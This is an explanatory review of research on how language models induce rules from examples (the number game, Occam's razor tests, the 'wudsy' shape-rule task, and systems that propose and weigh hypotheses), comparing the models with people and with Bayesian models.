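Missing facts do not appear to be the main problem. Every model had an F1 score of at least 0.81 on single cities, but the models did not do well on the city game when given the task alone. On single numbers, the scores ranged from 0.38 for Mistral-7B to 0.98 for GPT-4o, but even GPT-4o did not do well on both games. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found no relation between what a model knew and how sensitive it was to coincidences.

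The property list helped the small models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B more on cities, where they already had most of the facts, than on numbers, where their knowledge was weakest. This adds indirect evidence that the list did not work by filling gaps in their knowledge, since that should have helped most on numbers.

The argument is weaker for the small models on numbers, since Llama-3-8B scored 0 on recognising squares and cubes. GPT-4o also dropped from 0.98 on single numbers to 0.78 on sets of numbers, and the task requires finding what all the examples share. Missing knowledge may therefore have contributed to the results for numbers, but it can't explain the results for cities.

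### What the property list supplies

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can respond to suspicious coincidences once they have access to the candidate rules. On this reading, GPT-4o could already weigh rules but didn't access the relevant ones unprompted.

However, with this list the model no longer has to think of any rules or work out whether a number satisfies them. The listed properties are the same 33 rules that the scoring uses, and the list states which of them hold for each example and for the number in question. People had no such list, so GPT-4o's match with them shows that it can reach similar answers with more help.

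A model could even pass without tracking how many numbers a rule covers. For example, 64 and 96 are both listed as even, divisible by 4 and divisible by 8. A learner that accepts only numbers with every shared property will accept exactly the multiples of 8. This is the narrowest rule, but the learner found it by matching words in the prompt. Each further example tends to shorten the list of shared properties, so the same learner would also appear to respond to more evidence.

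GPT-4o doesn't seem to have followed that recipe consistently. Following it would mean accepting no more numbers than the narrowest rule covers, so GPT-4o should have said yes at most about as often as the Bayesian model (12%), but it said yes to 25%. Nobody has established what it did instead. A useful control would be to name the 33 properties without saying which numbers have them.

The worked demonstrations are better evidence that GPT-4o already had the ability, at least on numbers. They name only two of the 33 properties, so the model had to find the others itself. They also don't teach a preference for narrow rules, because "divisible by 3" and "odd" are each the only property of the 33 that fits the examples given. They show only that the program follows a nameable property and answers "no" to numbers without it, which was enough for GPT-4o.

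The city demonstrations reveal more about which rule to prefer. One of them rejects Madrid after Beijing, Riyadh, Karachi and Phnom Penh because the program seems to produce Asian cities. All five cities are in the northern hemisphere, so this demonstration already shows a narrow rule being chosen over a broad one.

### Why o1-mini looked too narrow and these models too broad

Bazigaran and Sohn found that o1-mini accepted little besides the example when given a single number. The study that found models don't favour narrow rules tested mostly different models, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The two studies roughly agree on the models they share, since Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly everything in Bazigaran and Sohn's experiment too.

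The studies also allowed different candidate rules. Bazigaran and Sohn's candidates included "16 and nothing else", but among the 33 properties, the narrowest that fits 16 is "powers of four".

The two studies differ most in their scoring. A learner who accepts only 16 gets an F1 score of 0.40 for "powers of four", 0.25 for "powers of two" and 0.04 for "even numbers". By Padmanabhan and colleagues' first measure, this learner prefers the narrowest rule, even though it hasn't generalised at all. If it sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 and accepts only those numbers, its score for "powers of two" rises to 0.73, so their second measure rises too. By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Bazigaran and Sohn used, the same behaviour is very different from people's.

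So in the other study, o1-mini's answers to single examples might have looked like a strong preference for narrow rules. The two sets of results are compatible, but a proper comparison would need the same models, prompts and scores. Results for newer models don't yet provide one. Wu and colleagues describe only one number-game trial in detail for 2026 models. It uses 15, 39 and 35, and "odd" is the only one of the 33 properties that fits all three, so the trial can't show whether a model prefers narrower rules.

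### A narrow rule is not always a simple one

A rule is narrower if it accepts fewer items and simpler if it can be stated more briefly. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" is narrower than "powers of two" but less simple. In the Bayesian account, narrowness raises a rule's likelihood, while simplicity can raise its prior.

The two can therefore favour different rules. Suppose each exception makes a rule ten times less plausible beforehand, so the rule with two exceptions starts at a disadvantage of 100 to 1. Each random draw other than 4 or 32 favours this narrower rule by a factor of 7/5, so it would take 14 such draws for it to become the more probable one.

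In other problems, the simpler rule is also the narrower one. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of symbols from two kinds of source. In the simpler kind, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, and in the more complex kind they depend on the last three. The complex kind includes the simpler one as a special case, so it can fit any sequence that the simpler one produces. The trained networks still used the simpler description when it was sufficient and the complex one when it wasn't. Deora and colleagues explain this by Bayesian reasoning much like the size principle: the more complex kind spreads its probability over more patterns and so gives each less.

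They also gave GPT-4 example strings of bits (zeros and ones), each with a one-bit answer. The answer could be a copy of the first bit or the more common value among the second, fourth and fifth bits. Each rule gives 1 for exactly half of all possible strings, so neither is narrower. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. This suggests that it prefers simpler rules even when they aren't narrower, although a rule about the first bit may also be easier to notice. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) offers broader support, reporting a strong correlation between how well models learn a concept and how short a logical formula for it can be.

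### Explaining observations with as few hypotheses as possible

Occam's razor is the preference for the simplest sufficient explanation. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested models for this preference with problems in which the simplest answer is often the broad one. They invented categories with names such as "dalpist", arranged them in a tree and hid some of the facts. The model had to propose hypotheses that explained a set of observations.

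In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The correct answer is "Dalpists are rainy". Another possible answer is that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This also explains all three observations and is narrower, since it implies nothing about gergits, but it takes three hypotheses instead of one.

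Sun and Saparov scored answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation, while strong accuracy requires an exact match with the hidden facts. The quality score measures how much work each hypothesis does:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{average number of uses per proposed hypothesis}}{\text{average number of uses per correct hypothesis}}$$

A hypothesis counts as used each time it appears in a proof of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs and has a quality of 1. The three narrower hypotheses appear in one proof each, so the answer that gives all three has a quality of 1/3.

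All models exceeded 80% on both kinds of accuracy when there was one hypothesis to find and the tree had a single level. Scores fell as the trees got deeper, and fell faster when a problem needed several hypotheses.

| Levels in the tree | Hypotheses needed (average) | Known facts (average) | Observations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 25.5 | 15.2 |
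| 4 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 20.0 |

Accuracy dropped from above 80% with one level to below 50% with two for every model except GPT-4o. The number of hypotheses barely changes at that step, so it can't be the whole cause. Sun and Saparov attribute the drop to combining several hypotheses with a more complicated tree. With four levels, the models still explained all the observations in at least 20% of problems, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

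The newest models tested, o3 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026), did much better than Llama3-70B. On the shallower trees, their answers nearly always explained the observations. The answers matched the hidden facts clearly less often, and that score fell faster as the trees got deeper.

The wrong answers contained several kinds of error. Some models reversed a relation, for instance by producing the rule that all mammals are cats. Others invented names, or added a hypothesis that followed from one they had already given. Some repeated observations as hypotheses, which is the counterpart of answering "16 and nothing else" in the number game. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model chose rules that were too narrow.

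Eight worked demonstrations raised strong accuracy and quality on trees with three or four levels, but only when they used trees of the same depth. Demonstrations with a single level and one hypothesis made no significant difference. Sun and Saparov suggest that the deeper demonstrations teach models how to move through the tree. These demonstrations may also show what kind of answer is wanted. The chain-of-thought prompt requires hypotheses that explain all the observations but doesn't require as few as possible, so a longer valid answer still meets its requirements.

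Sun and Saparov conclude that models can't match human parsimony, but they didn't measure how well people solve these problems. They asked three graduates to choose the best of three ready-made answers and told them to prefer concise ones. The majority choice agreed with the quality score on 79 of 100 problems. This supports the score as a measure of what people prefer when they are looking for concise explanations, but producing such an explanation is harder than choosing one.

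### Labels, instructions and the amount of evidence

Prompts also change which rule a model follows when neither candidate is narrower. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples that fit two rules equally well. In one case, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could depend on the opinion or on the subject. When tested on positive restaurant reviews, where the two rules give different labels, GPT-3 strongly favoured the opinion rule.

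Across all tasks, the instruction-tuned version used the less conventional rule, such as one based on subject or punctuation, for 30.5% of the test items. Replacing the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful ones raised this to 54.9%, and an instruction that named the intended rule raised it to 54.7%. Adding a short explanation to every example had the largest effect, raising it to 64.3%. Examples that ruled out the other interpretation raised it to 51.6%, slightly less than meaningful labels did, even though the labels only hinted at the rule.

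The version without instruction training barely responded to instructions, though it did respond to labels. Strong preferences were also hard to shift. The instruction-trained version kept sorting reviews by opinion when an instruction told it to use punctuation. In a separate test, it still sorted by opinion even when some of the examples fitted only the punctuation rule. Si and colleagues put their examples in random order because earlier research had found that order affects a model's answers.

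More evidence can change the preferred rule even when the wording of the task stays the same. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 models sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. After a few flips, the models continued with random-looking sequences, but after more, they switched sharply to repeating the pattern. They moved from a very broad hypothesis, a fair coin that can produce any sequence, to a very narrow one, a pattern that allows only one sequence. The models did this without a list of candidate patterns, but they had dozens of flips to work from, and language models are trained to continue text.

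Bigelow and colleagues take the sharp switch as a sign that the models pick one hypothesis instead of averaging over several, but averaging can also produce a steep change. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of the pattern relative to a fair coin. If a fair coin starts out 1,000 times as plausible as the pattern, the probability of the pattern rises from 11% after seven matching flips to 89% after thirteen.

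## Learning logical rules about shapes, colours and sizes

In the number game, the learner sees only numbers that the program accepts. Psychologists also use a harder task, in which the rules combine several properties and the learner finds out which items fit and which don't. The main collection of human answers comes from *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016). In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested ten language models on the same rules and concluded that a language model can predict people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the task. The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted their paper for its February 2026 issue, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

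### What makes a shape "wudsy"

Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five shapes and marked the ones they thought were wudsy. They then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen while they judged the next set. They did this for 25 sets, or about 75 shapes. Each shape was a circle, triangle or rectangle, coloured blue, green or yellow, in one of three sizes.

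Some of the rules, such as "blue or small", are propositional. They depend only on a shape's own properties, combined with words like "and", "or" and "not". The others, such as "same colour as another object in the set", are quantified. They depend on the rest of the set and need notions like "some", "every" or "exactly one".

Suppose a set contains a small blue circle, a large blue triangle and a medium green circle. Under the rule "same colour as another object", the two blue shapes are wudsy. Without the triangle, the blue circle would not be wudsy. Under the rule "blue or small", the blue circle is wudsy whatever else is in the set.

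Loo and colleagues used 112 rules (the original paper counts 108), of which 34 are propositional and 78 quantified. Piantadosi and colleagues recruited 1,596 people online, and about 20 people judged each sequence of sets. Participants were right 78% of the time, while guessing at the correct overall rate would have given 56%.

People learned "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue", and "blue or green" more easily than a rule that mixes colour and shape. Quantified rules varied in difficulty, with "one of the smallest" in the easiest third of the rules and "exactly one element is blue" in the hardest third. Many participants made mistakes for a while and then answered almost perfectly, as if they had suddenly found the rule. The average learning curve rises gradually because participants improved at different points.

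### The probabilistic language of thought

The Bayesian account of this task, the probabilistic language of thought, assumes that people build rules by combining a small set of basic concepts, or primitives. These include properties like "blue", connectives like "and", and sometimes quantifiers.

Each step in building a rule has a probability, and the rule's prior is the product of these probabilities. Longer rules therefore tend to have lower priors. The model then updates each rule's probability using the labelled examples. It assumes that labels usually follow the rule but are sometimes random, and it gives less weight to older examples.

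As a simplified example without the weighting, if one label in ten is decided by a coin flip, a rule gives probability 0.95 to each label it gets right and 0.05 to each one it gets wrong. If a long rule starts out 100 times less plausible than a short one, each label that only the long rule gets right multiplies its odds against the short rule by 19, so after two such labels the long rule is favoured by 361 to 100.

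The size principle does not apply here, because the experimenters chose the shapes without regard to the rule (weak sampling). If two rules fit all the labels equally well, only the prior determines which is more probable.

The choice of primitives determines which rules are short. "Circle or blue, but not both" is an exclusive-or rule. With only "and", "or" and "not", it has to be written as "circle and not blue, or blue and not circle". If exclusive-or were a primitive, the rule would be about as short as "circle or blue" and should be about as easy to learn. Piantadosi and colleagues compared many sets of primitives with people's answers. The set that matched best included varied connectives, as well as quantifiers over individual objects but not over collections of objects.

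### How accurately models label the shapes

In their first experiment, Loo and colleagues described each shape in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and asked the models to label it true or false. The prompt still included the correct labels for earlier sets. GPT-4's answers date from April 2024. Gemma-7B is a small open model that Google released that year.

| Label accuracy | Propositional: all items | Propositional: last quarter | Quantified: all items | Quantified: last quarter |
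|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.858 | 0.932 | 0.737 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4 | 0.908 | 0.987 | 0.701 | 0.737 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.886 | 0.969 | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.875 | 0.953 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.761 | 0.857 | 0.652 | 0.697 |

GPT-4 did better than the average person on propositional rules and worse on quantified ones. Gemma-7B did about as well as people on both. GPT-4's score for the last quarter fell in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules, and Gemma-7B's on 12.5%, compared with about 18% for a randomly chosen person.

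Gemma-7B had an advantage on the quantified rules, though, because it labelled one shape at a time and received the correct label before the next. People and GPT-4 had to label the whole set before receiving the correct labels. If the rule is "unique largest", once one shape has been labelled true, a learner can infer that the remaining shapes in the set are false.

A learner can also score highly on propositional rules without inferring them. There are only 27 kinds of shape (three shapes in three colours and three sizes), and a propositional rule always gives the same kind the same label. Each kind has a 1/9 chance of appearing in any set, so the chance that it hasn't appeared in any of the first 21 sets is $(8/9)^{21}$, or about 8%. So roughly 92% of the shapes in the last quarter are of a kind the learner has already seen labelled. A learner who reused those labels and guessed the rest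 at random would be right about 96% of the time, which is better than people and close to the best models.

The scores over all 25 sets are better evidence that GPT-4 generalised, because only about two thirds of the shapes repeat an earlier kind. Even if GPT-4 got all the repeats right by looking them up, it would still have needed to get about 73% of the new kinds right to score 0.908.

Looking up labels doesn't work for quantified rules, because the same kind of shape can fit the rule in one set and not in another. But scores on these rules are still hard to interpret, because some of the rules fit so few shapes that a learner can do well by rejecting nearly everything. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", the Bayesian model's top rule was "larger than itself", which no object satisfies but which matched 97% of the labels. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, still scored 0.709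 on quantified rules in the last quarter of a shorter version of the task with 14 sets.

### Conflicting results for GPT-4

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023), an earlier study with the same rules and human answers, found that GPT-4 performed well below people. It tested GPT-4 on the first 15 of the 25 sets, mainly as a comparison for a system in which a language model proposes rules and a Bayesian procedure weighs them. GPT-4's own answers explained only about 42% of the variation in people's answers.

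Loo and colleagues suggest that differences in the prompts may explain the disagreement. They listed the shapes one by one, each followed by its label, and presented the labels of earlier sets as if GPT-4 had given them. Ellis grouped the shapes into positive and negative examples, asked for labels in an ordinary question and included some sample rules. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies.

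In March 2025, Loo and colleagues tried to repeat their result with the same named version of GPT-4. It again scored 0.987 in the last quarter on propositional rules, but its score on quantified rules fell from 0.737 to 0.693. They attribute the drop to changes at OpenAI, but they had also changed the instructions to ask GPT-4 to describe its best guess at the rule before labelling. GPT-4 had scored 0.687 on quantified rules in their second experiment, in April 2024, when they had also asked it for a rule. The new instructions may therefore explain much of the drop.

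Both studies may be right about what they measured, but GPT-4 reaches human accuracy on this task only with certain prompts. That it does so is clearer for propositional rules than for quantified ones.

### The rules GPT-4 stated

In the second experiment, Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the rule concisely before it labelled each new set. They converted its descriptions into short programs and checked which shapes each program accepted. For comparison, they used the Bayesian model's most probable rule at the same point.

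On propositional rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule for 96.3% of shapes. But by the last set, it had recovered the true rule in 15 of 34 cases (44.1%), compared with 28 of 34 (82.4%) for the Bayesian model. A rule counted as recovered if it fitted every label seen so far, even if its wording differed from the true rule's. GPT-4 recovered none of the quantified rules, while the Bayesian model recovered 22.7%.

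| True rule | GPT-4's stated rule | Labels it fits | Bayesian model's top rule | Labels it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and not blue | Green or yellow circle | 100% | Green circle | 96% |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle | 70% | Blue or small | 100% |
| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% | Circle if and only if yellow or green | 100% |
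| Larger than a blue object | Large, and blue or yellow | 78% | Larger than a blue object | 100% |
| Same colour as another object | Large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | 39% | Same colour as an object that differs in size or shape | 100% |

In the first row, GPT-4 found the right rule without using "not". Every circle that isn't blue must be green or yellow, so the two descriptions apply to the same objects.

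In the third row, GPT-4 fails to learn an exclusive-or rule. The true rule accepts 12 of the 27 kinds of object: six kinds of circle that aren't blue and six kinds of blue triangle or rectangle. GPT-4's rule accepts only two of these 12, both circles, so it is correct for 17 kinds, two more than a rule that rejects everything.

GPT-4 failed on all three exclusive-or rules, two of which are logically equivalent. "Circle or not blue, but not both" accepts blue circles and anything that is neither blue nor a circle, as does the negation of "circle or blue, but not both". For one of these two, GPT-4 gave a rule that excluded medium and large blue shapes, which fitted 74% of the labels. For the other, it answered "green or triangle", which fitted 53%. The Bayesian model, helped by a primitive for "if and only if", found "blue if and only if circle" both times.

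Many of GPT-4's rules read like partial lists of shapes that had been wudsy before. A complete list can express a propositional rule by including every kind of shape the rule accepts, but no list can express a quantified rule like "same colour as another object", because the answer depends on the other shapes. This may be why GPT-4 never recovered a quantified rule.

That doesn't show GPT-4 was unable to think of such rules. The instructions mentioned that other objects in the group might matter, but gave no example of how. Ellis's study used GPT-4 to propose rules and included samples such as "the biggest yellow object" in its prompts. When that system learned a quantified concept, it usually stated the correct rule. Loo and colleagues also think naming quantifiers in the prompt might help, but they didn't try it.

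They take the 96.3% agreement as a sign that GPT-4's stated rules and its labels come from a common representation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 may just have applied the rule, which it wrote immediately before the labels. The agreement is weak evidence of how it labelled shapes in the first experiment, when it wrote no rule. Its labels were more accurate in that experiment, at 0.987 against 0.934 in the last quarter of propositional rules. If those labels had come from rules like the ones in the table, they should have been less accurate.

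### Matching human learning curves

Two learners can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. In their third experiment, Loo and colleagues therefore compared the model with people shape by shape. They squared the correlation between the probability that the model assigned to "true" for each shape and the share of people who had called that shape wudsy. The result, $R^2$, is the share of variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities explain.

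Loo and colleagues used Gemma-7B because its weights are public and can be adjusted. Each rule has two sequences of sets, and they trained Gemma-7B on people's answers to one and tested it on the other. The training target was the share of people who said yes to each shape, not the correct label. The Bayesian model's parameters had been fitted to human answers to the same training sequences.

After this tuning, Gemma-7B explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to the new sequences. Compared rule by rule, it matched people significantly better than the Bayesian model did. A model tuned on the correct labels instead had an accuracy of 0.927 but explained only 57.6% of the variation, so learning to get the rules right isn't enough to reproduce the pattern in people's answers.

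In the learning curves, people's accuracy sometimes drops sharply at a particular shape, probably because that shape contradicts the rule most of them favour by then. The tuned Gemma-7B's accuracy often dropped at the same shapes. When it learned a rule well, it usually made mistakes similar to people's along the way. The Bayesian model learned more rules, including some that people generally failed to learn, but its learning curves were often less like people's.

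People also learned some rules that Gemma-7B didn't. On "same colour as another object", people and the Bayesian model reached high accuracy, while the tuned Gemma-7B stayed near chance.

Both models learned from the same human data, but Gemma-7B was more flexible. Fitting the Bayesian model involves adjusting the probabilities of a few dozen primitives and some settings for noise and memory. Loo and colleagues adjusted about 2% of Gemma-7B's weights, more than 100 million numbers. Testing on new sequences guards against simple memorising, but Gemma-7B could still have learned general habits in people's answers that have little to do with logical concepts, such as how they respond after a mistake.

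Lake and colleagues applied the two-stage training from their number-game study to these rules, again with a small network that never learned language. They scored each model by the log probability it gave to people's answers on unseen data. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Score on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −79,023 |
| Network trained only to imitate the Bayesian model | −77,250 |
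| Network trained only on people's answers | −106,926 |
| Network trained on both, in that order | −69,424 |

A network can therefore beat the Bayesian model on these rules without any training on language. Human answers evidently contain patterns that the Bayesian model misses but a network can learn through tuning. But the network did very badly when it learned from human answers alone, because it first needed something like the Bayesian model's knowledge of rules. Gemma-7B had no such preparation, so its general training on text probably supplied some of that knowledge. Its result is therefore more impressive than it looks from the comparison with the Bayesian model alone.

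### Rules that Gemma-7B had not seen

The training and test sequences in the third experiment used the same 112 rules, so Gemma-7B might have learned a separate trick for each rule. In the fourth experiment, Loo and colleagues tuned it on 92 rules and tested it on the other 20. It matched people about as well on those 20 as the version tuned on all 112 did.

Some of the unseen rules were less new than the term suggests. Loo and colleagues suggest that tuning on the negation of "circle or blue, but not both" may have helped with the unseen rule "circle or not blue, but not both". These are two wordings of one rule, as the second experiment's results illustrated. The collection contains other duplicates, such as "circle implies blue" and "not blue implies not circle". A stricter test would group rules with the same extension and leave out whole groups.

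Loo and colleagues also tested two rules from Ellis's study, "has the majority colour" and "has the least common colour", which don't closely resemble any of the original 112. The 16 people in Ellis's study learned both within a few sets. Tuning Gemma-7B on the original rules barely changed its answers on either one. Adding the least-common-colour rule to the training raised $R^2$ on the majority-colour rule only from 0 to 0.22. The Bayesian model also fails on both, because its primitives can't express them.

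The tuning therefore carried over to new combinations of familiar parts, but not to new parts. People managed both.

### More than an implementation of the Bayesian account?

Critics of neural networks as theories of the mind have long argued that a network that reasons logically might only be carrying out a symbolic theory in different hardware, in which case it would explain nothing that the symbolic theory doesn't. Loo and colleagues argue that language models are not merely implementing the Bayesian account. The tuned model fits people better than the Bayesian model does, and GPT-4 states rules of a different kind. They say neither difference would be likely if the language models were only implementing that account.

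Loo and colleagues' argument combines results from two language models. The rules came from GPT-4, but the tuned Gemma-7B was the model that matched people closely, and it was never prompted to state its rules. They therefore have no single model that both matches people closely and is known to form rules unlike the Bayesian ones.

The result also counts against only one version of the Bayesian account, with one set of primitives and a simple treatment of memory. A version with different primitives or a better account of forgetting might match people more closely. Loo and colleagues call their evidence on this question suggestive, and they can't tell whether the difference lies in the primitives, in the way the learner revises its rules, or in both. The results don't cover newer models. Loo and colleagues suggest testing Gemma 2 and Llama 3 next, both of which date from 2024.

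They raise the possibility that people also use long, patched-together rules like GPT-4's. That would explain why the Bayesian model fits people less well on quantified rules, but there are no comparable human rule statements to check it against. Piantadosi and colleagues did ask participants what "wudsy" meant after sets 5, 10 and 25, but left the answers unanalysed because so many were ambiguous. For example, people wrote "tallest" both when ties were allowed and when they weren't. Such answers can't reveal a person's exact rule, but they might still show whether people were listing kinds of shapes or comparing the shapes in a set.

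## Generating candidate rules and searching among them

The Bayesian models of the number game and the "wudsy" task weigh rules that researchers listed in advance, or that a program assembled from parts the researchers had chosen. They can't learn any other rule. A language model can propose rules without such a list. When asked for a rule that fits some examples, it gives one in ordinary words, and it may give a different one if asked again. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model proposes many rules and a separate procedure chooses among them. Some of these systems only discard rules that contradict the examples, while others also weigh the rules that remain.

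### Hypothesis Search

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on tasks in which a hidden rule turns an input into an output. The model sees a few input-output pairs and has to produce the output for a new input. In List Functions, a collection of 250 tasks, the inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, and the rule might be to sort the list. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), they are grids of coloured cells, and the rule might be to rotate the grid.

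On ARC, the method had five steps:

1. GPT-4 sees the example pairs, written as grids of numbers, and describes a possible rule in words. Wang and colleagues sampled 64 descriptions per task, at a temperature of 1 so that they would differ.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 descriptions into eight.
3. For each of the eight, GPT-4 writes eight Python programs that carry out the rule.
4. A computer runs all 64 programs on the example inputs. If a program reproduces every example output, the system runs it on the new input and submits the result.
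5. If no program succeeds, GPT-4 sees where the programs went wrong and revises them, up to three times. If that fails too, the system uses the program that got the most examples right.

Wang and colleagues used the second step to save money. Testing a single description could cost $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost up to $96 per task. They skipped the step on easier tasks such as List Functions, where they had GPT-4 write one program for each of 64 descriptions.

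| GPT-4's accuracy | Direct answer | Programs only | Rules in words, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List Functions (100 tasks) | 31% | 59% | 69% |
| One-dimensional version of ARC (108 tasks) | 39.6% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| ARC (100 tasks) | 17% | 23% | 30% |

These scores are now dated, but comparing them still shows which steps mattered. Direct answering is at a disadvantage because the other two methods made dozens of attempts and could check them against the examples. It is fairer to compare the two methods that use programs, since both wrote a similar number of programs. Between these two, stating rules in words before writing programs added 7 to 12 points.

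On ARC, though, most of that gain may have come from the revisions. The full method scored 24% before any revision, only one point more than programs alone, and Wang and colleagues mention no revisions for the programs-only version. Stating rules made no difference on a set of text transformations, where GPT-4 scored 94.3% with or without them.

Removing the programs lowered accuracy more. GPT-4 scored 19% on ARC when it stated a rule and then worked out the output itself. It did no better with human-written rules, so it often failed to apply even a good rule to these grids.

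On ARC, the method lost the most tasks at the first step, when GPT-4 proposed candidate rules. The 64 descriptions included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 tasks. When a person picked out a correct description, GPT-4 turned it into a working program for 33 of those 49. Without that help, the system solved 28 of them, plus two others. Condensing the descriptions sometimes dropped the correct rule or made it vague.

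### When checking isn't enough

In these experiments, a program that reproduced all the examples almost always also gave the right answer for the new input, and Wang and colleagues found only one exception. It is hard to reproduce several whole grids or lists by accident, so the system could safely use the first program that fitted.

In the number game, many rules fit the few numbers that the learner sees. Checking rules against these numbers removes those that don't fit but can't choose among the rest.

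Ellis therefore weighed the rules that a language model proposed, using Tenenbaum's formulas with a few dozen proposals in place of the 5,083 fixed rules. If $S$ is the set of distinct proposals and $X$ the examples, each rule $h$ gets the weight

$$w(h) = \frac{p(h)\,p(X \mid h)}{\sum_{h' \in S} p(h')\,p(X \mid h')}$$

and the probability that the concept includes a new number is the total weight of the proposals that accept it.

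Suppose the examples are 9, 36 and 81, and a language model proposes five rules. Weighing these rules requires a prior. For number concepts, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple one, $p(h) \propto e^{-\text{number of words}}$, which makes a rule about 2.7 times less plausible for each extra word. The likelihood in this example follows the size principle.

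| Proposed rule | Words | Members up to 100 | Fits all three? | Prior × likelihood (millionths) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 2 | 50 | No | 0 | 0% |
| Multiples of three | 3 | 33 | Yes | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Multiples of nine | 3 | 11 | Yes | 37 | 9% |
| Square numbers | 2 | 10 | Yes | 135 | 32% |
| Squares of multiples of three | 5 | 3 | Yes | 250 | 59% |

Checking eliminates "odd numbers" because 36 is even, but it doesn't rank the four rules that remain. A system that used the first consistent rule it found might pick "multiples of three" and accept 30. Weighting multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood. For "square numbers", the prior is $e^{-2}$ and the likelihood is $1/10^3$, which gives a weight of 135 millionths. After weighting, the probability that the concept includes 30 is 0.3%, compared with 9% for 27 and 32% for 4.

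The example also shows a weakness of the prior, which depends on a rule's wording even though the rule's members determine the predictions. "Squares of numbers divisible by three" has the same three members as the last rule but takes six words instead of five. With that wording, the rule's weight falls to 35%, and "square numbers" becomes the highest-weighted rule at 51%.

### How Ellis set the prior and the likelihood

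In Ellis's version of the number game, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, proposed the rules and translated each into a short Python program. Running the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the rule's members. The likelihood of one example is then

$$p(x \mid h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{[x \in h]}{|h|} + \frac{\varepsilon}{100}$$

where $[x \in h]$ is 1 if the rule accepts $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that an example is just a random number. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the mismatch with 36 would make "odd numbers" 39 times less probable than if the example had been odd, instead of ruling it out. That leaves room for answers like those people gave after 8, 80 and 48, when they accepted other numbers ending in eight.

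Ellis counted each distinct rule once, however often the model proposed it. The standard method, importance sampling, keeps the repeats but divides each one's weight by the probability that the model would propose it. Ellis couldn't get those probabilities from GPT-4, which proposed the rules in his other experiment, but he could get them from Codex, so he tried both methods on the number game. Counting each rule once matched people's judgments slightly better than importance sampling did.

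He also compared two priors. The first was the probability that a small open language model gives to the sentence stating the rule. The second was a prior tuned on human answers. A separate network turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, $\phi(h)$, that represents its content, and the prior is

$$p_\theta(h) \propto \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(h))$$

Tuning sets the 384 weights in $\theta$ so that the averaged predictions come as close as possible to the share of people who accepted each item. It requires people only to judge items, not to put their rules into words.

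### How closely the weighted rules matched people

On the number game, Ellis compared the system's judgments with the ratings from Tenenbaum's eight participants. With 50 to 100 proposals, the system matched the ratings fairly well with an untuned prior and very closely with a tuned one. The match was much worse when the rules were written in Python instead of English, even with a tuned prior. It was also poor when Codex proposed rules without seeing the examples. When GPT-4 was asked directly whether each number belonged, its answers were quite unlike people's.

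The close match is less impressive because Ellis fitted about 400 parameters to ratings for just eight sets of examples. He tested the system on held-out ratings, but these apparently came from the same eight sets, so the result doesn't show that the tuned prior would work for new ones.

The logical rules about shapes were a harder test. GPT-4 proposed 100 rules after each set of shapes, and the system weighed them together with all its earlier proposals. With the tuned prior, the system explained 81% of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 42% for GPT-4 on its own. Its accuracy was within 3% of people's. Ellis found that tuning was essential because the untuned prior was highly sensitive to how a rule was phrased. When he tuned the system for correct answers instead of human ones, it did slightly better than people but matched their answers less well.

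Ellis's 81% is close to what Loo and colleagues later reached by tuning Gemma-7B, but he used fewer sets, so the two results aren't directly comparable. He adjusted only about 400 parameters, while they adjusted more than 100 million. Applying an explicit Bayesian step to a language model's proposals seems to make human answers predictable with far less fitting.

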